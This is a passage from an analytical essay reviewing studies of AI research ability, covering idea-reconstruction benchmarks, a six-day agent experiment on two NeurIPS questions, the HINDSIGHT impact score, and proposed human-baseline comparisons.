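The drop comes from one competition, on predicting rainfall from satellite data, where GPT-4o scored 47.5 without the human idea and 12.3 with it. On the other six, the human idea raised its average from −1.6 to 2.1. Both averages are close to zero, so being better at reconstructing ideas would have helped GPT-4o little as a researcher. Zhang and colleagues found that the methods a language model judged most innovative often did not perform best.

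These results are from early 2025 and are outdated for tasks with a clear numerical goal. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several 2026 experiments in which agents beat expert humans, for example at speeding up the training of small language models.

Their own experiment tested research without such a goal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the kind of data given to a model for tables has changed. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. The original papers' authors reviewed the agent's papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

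Both reviewers said that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled their own first approaches to the problem. A reconstruction benchmark rewards something close to this, and no model could have read these papers. The resemblance also fits Reichenbach's distinction, since a published paper may not mention its authors' early ideas. A reconstruction judge might therefore have marked the same hypotheses as misses.

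The agents also completed all of the engineering. They debugged their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They failed at deciding what to do next. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but got some positive results from the first and stopped after five hours. The other agent dropped its hypotheses after small tests failed and wrote a paper claiming that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". In about fifteen rounds of self-review, AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

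Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software reproduced nearly all of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. They also point out that nobody knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on steady improvement on well-specified targets. If most progress comes from steady improvement, these failures matter less.

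### Ideas that matter afterwards

An oral presentation reflects what a committee thought of a paper when it accepted it. Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, scored ideas by what happened later. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics, half of them with access to papers published before June 2023 and half with only the name of the topic. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches. Each later paper has an impact score

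h = 0.6 × c + 0.4 × v

where c is its citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if a leading conference published it. An idea receives the highest h among the papers it matches, or 0 if it matches none.

The ideas written with access to earlier papers averaged 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. An LLM judge rated the two groups about the same for overall quality (7.44 and 7.40 out of ten). Among the 100 ideas written with access to papers, those the judge considered more novel tended to have lower impact scores, with a rank correlation of −0.29. For the other 100 ideas, the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

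Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But a judge could be right about novelty and still produce a negative correlation, because most later work builds on earlier work, so an idea far from earlier work will usually be far from later work too. The scores also depend less on citations than the formula suggests. The median for ideas generated with access to papers is 0.403, almost exactly what a barely cited paper at a leading conference would contribute. The model may also have seen some of the matching papers, because its training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict.

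Jiang acknowledges that the method undervalues ideas that open a new direction, and reconstruction has the same bias. But in a year or two, it would be easy to look for a link between reconstruction and later importance by checking whether the ICML orals that models matched have more citations than the ones they missed.

### Two missing comparisons

The papers on Reconstruction, *Sci-Reasoning*, PreScience and GIANTS report no score for human researchers working from the same references. The papers also don't test whether models with higher scores do better research.

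For a human baseline, researchers who confirmed that they hadn't read or heard about the target paper would write five hypotheses from the same bibliography, and the same judges would mark them. At two hours per paper, the 120 machine learning papers in Reconstruction would take 240 hours, about a twentieth of the time that participants spent on experiments in the study by Si and colleagues. If specialists matched 8% of the time, the models' low rates would mostly reflect how many ideas a bibliography allows. If they matched 30%, the models would be missing something that specialists can infer from the bibliography. A human rate of 2% would be the hardest to interpret, because the models could be better at this than people or could be using clues that have little to do with research. Comparing which papers each group matched would also show whether the models find only the obvious ideas.

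The second comparison is harder. One could run the seven models from Reconstruction as research agents and check whether they rank in the same order. But with only seven models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. A model that is better at everything would also do well on both tests, so the reconstruction score would need to predict research results better than, say, a coding benchmark does.

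Researchers could avoid both problems by testing the insights in an experiment. They could have the same agent carry out insights from GIANTS-4B and from the untrained Qwen3-4B, then have reviewers score the results blind. The two models differ only in their training, and GIANTS-4B produces insights much closer to the published ones. If the projects based on its insights turned out no better, resemblance to a published paper would be a poor target for training a research model.
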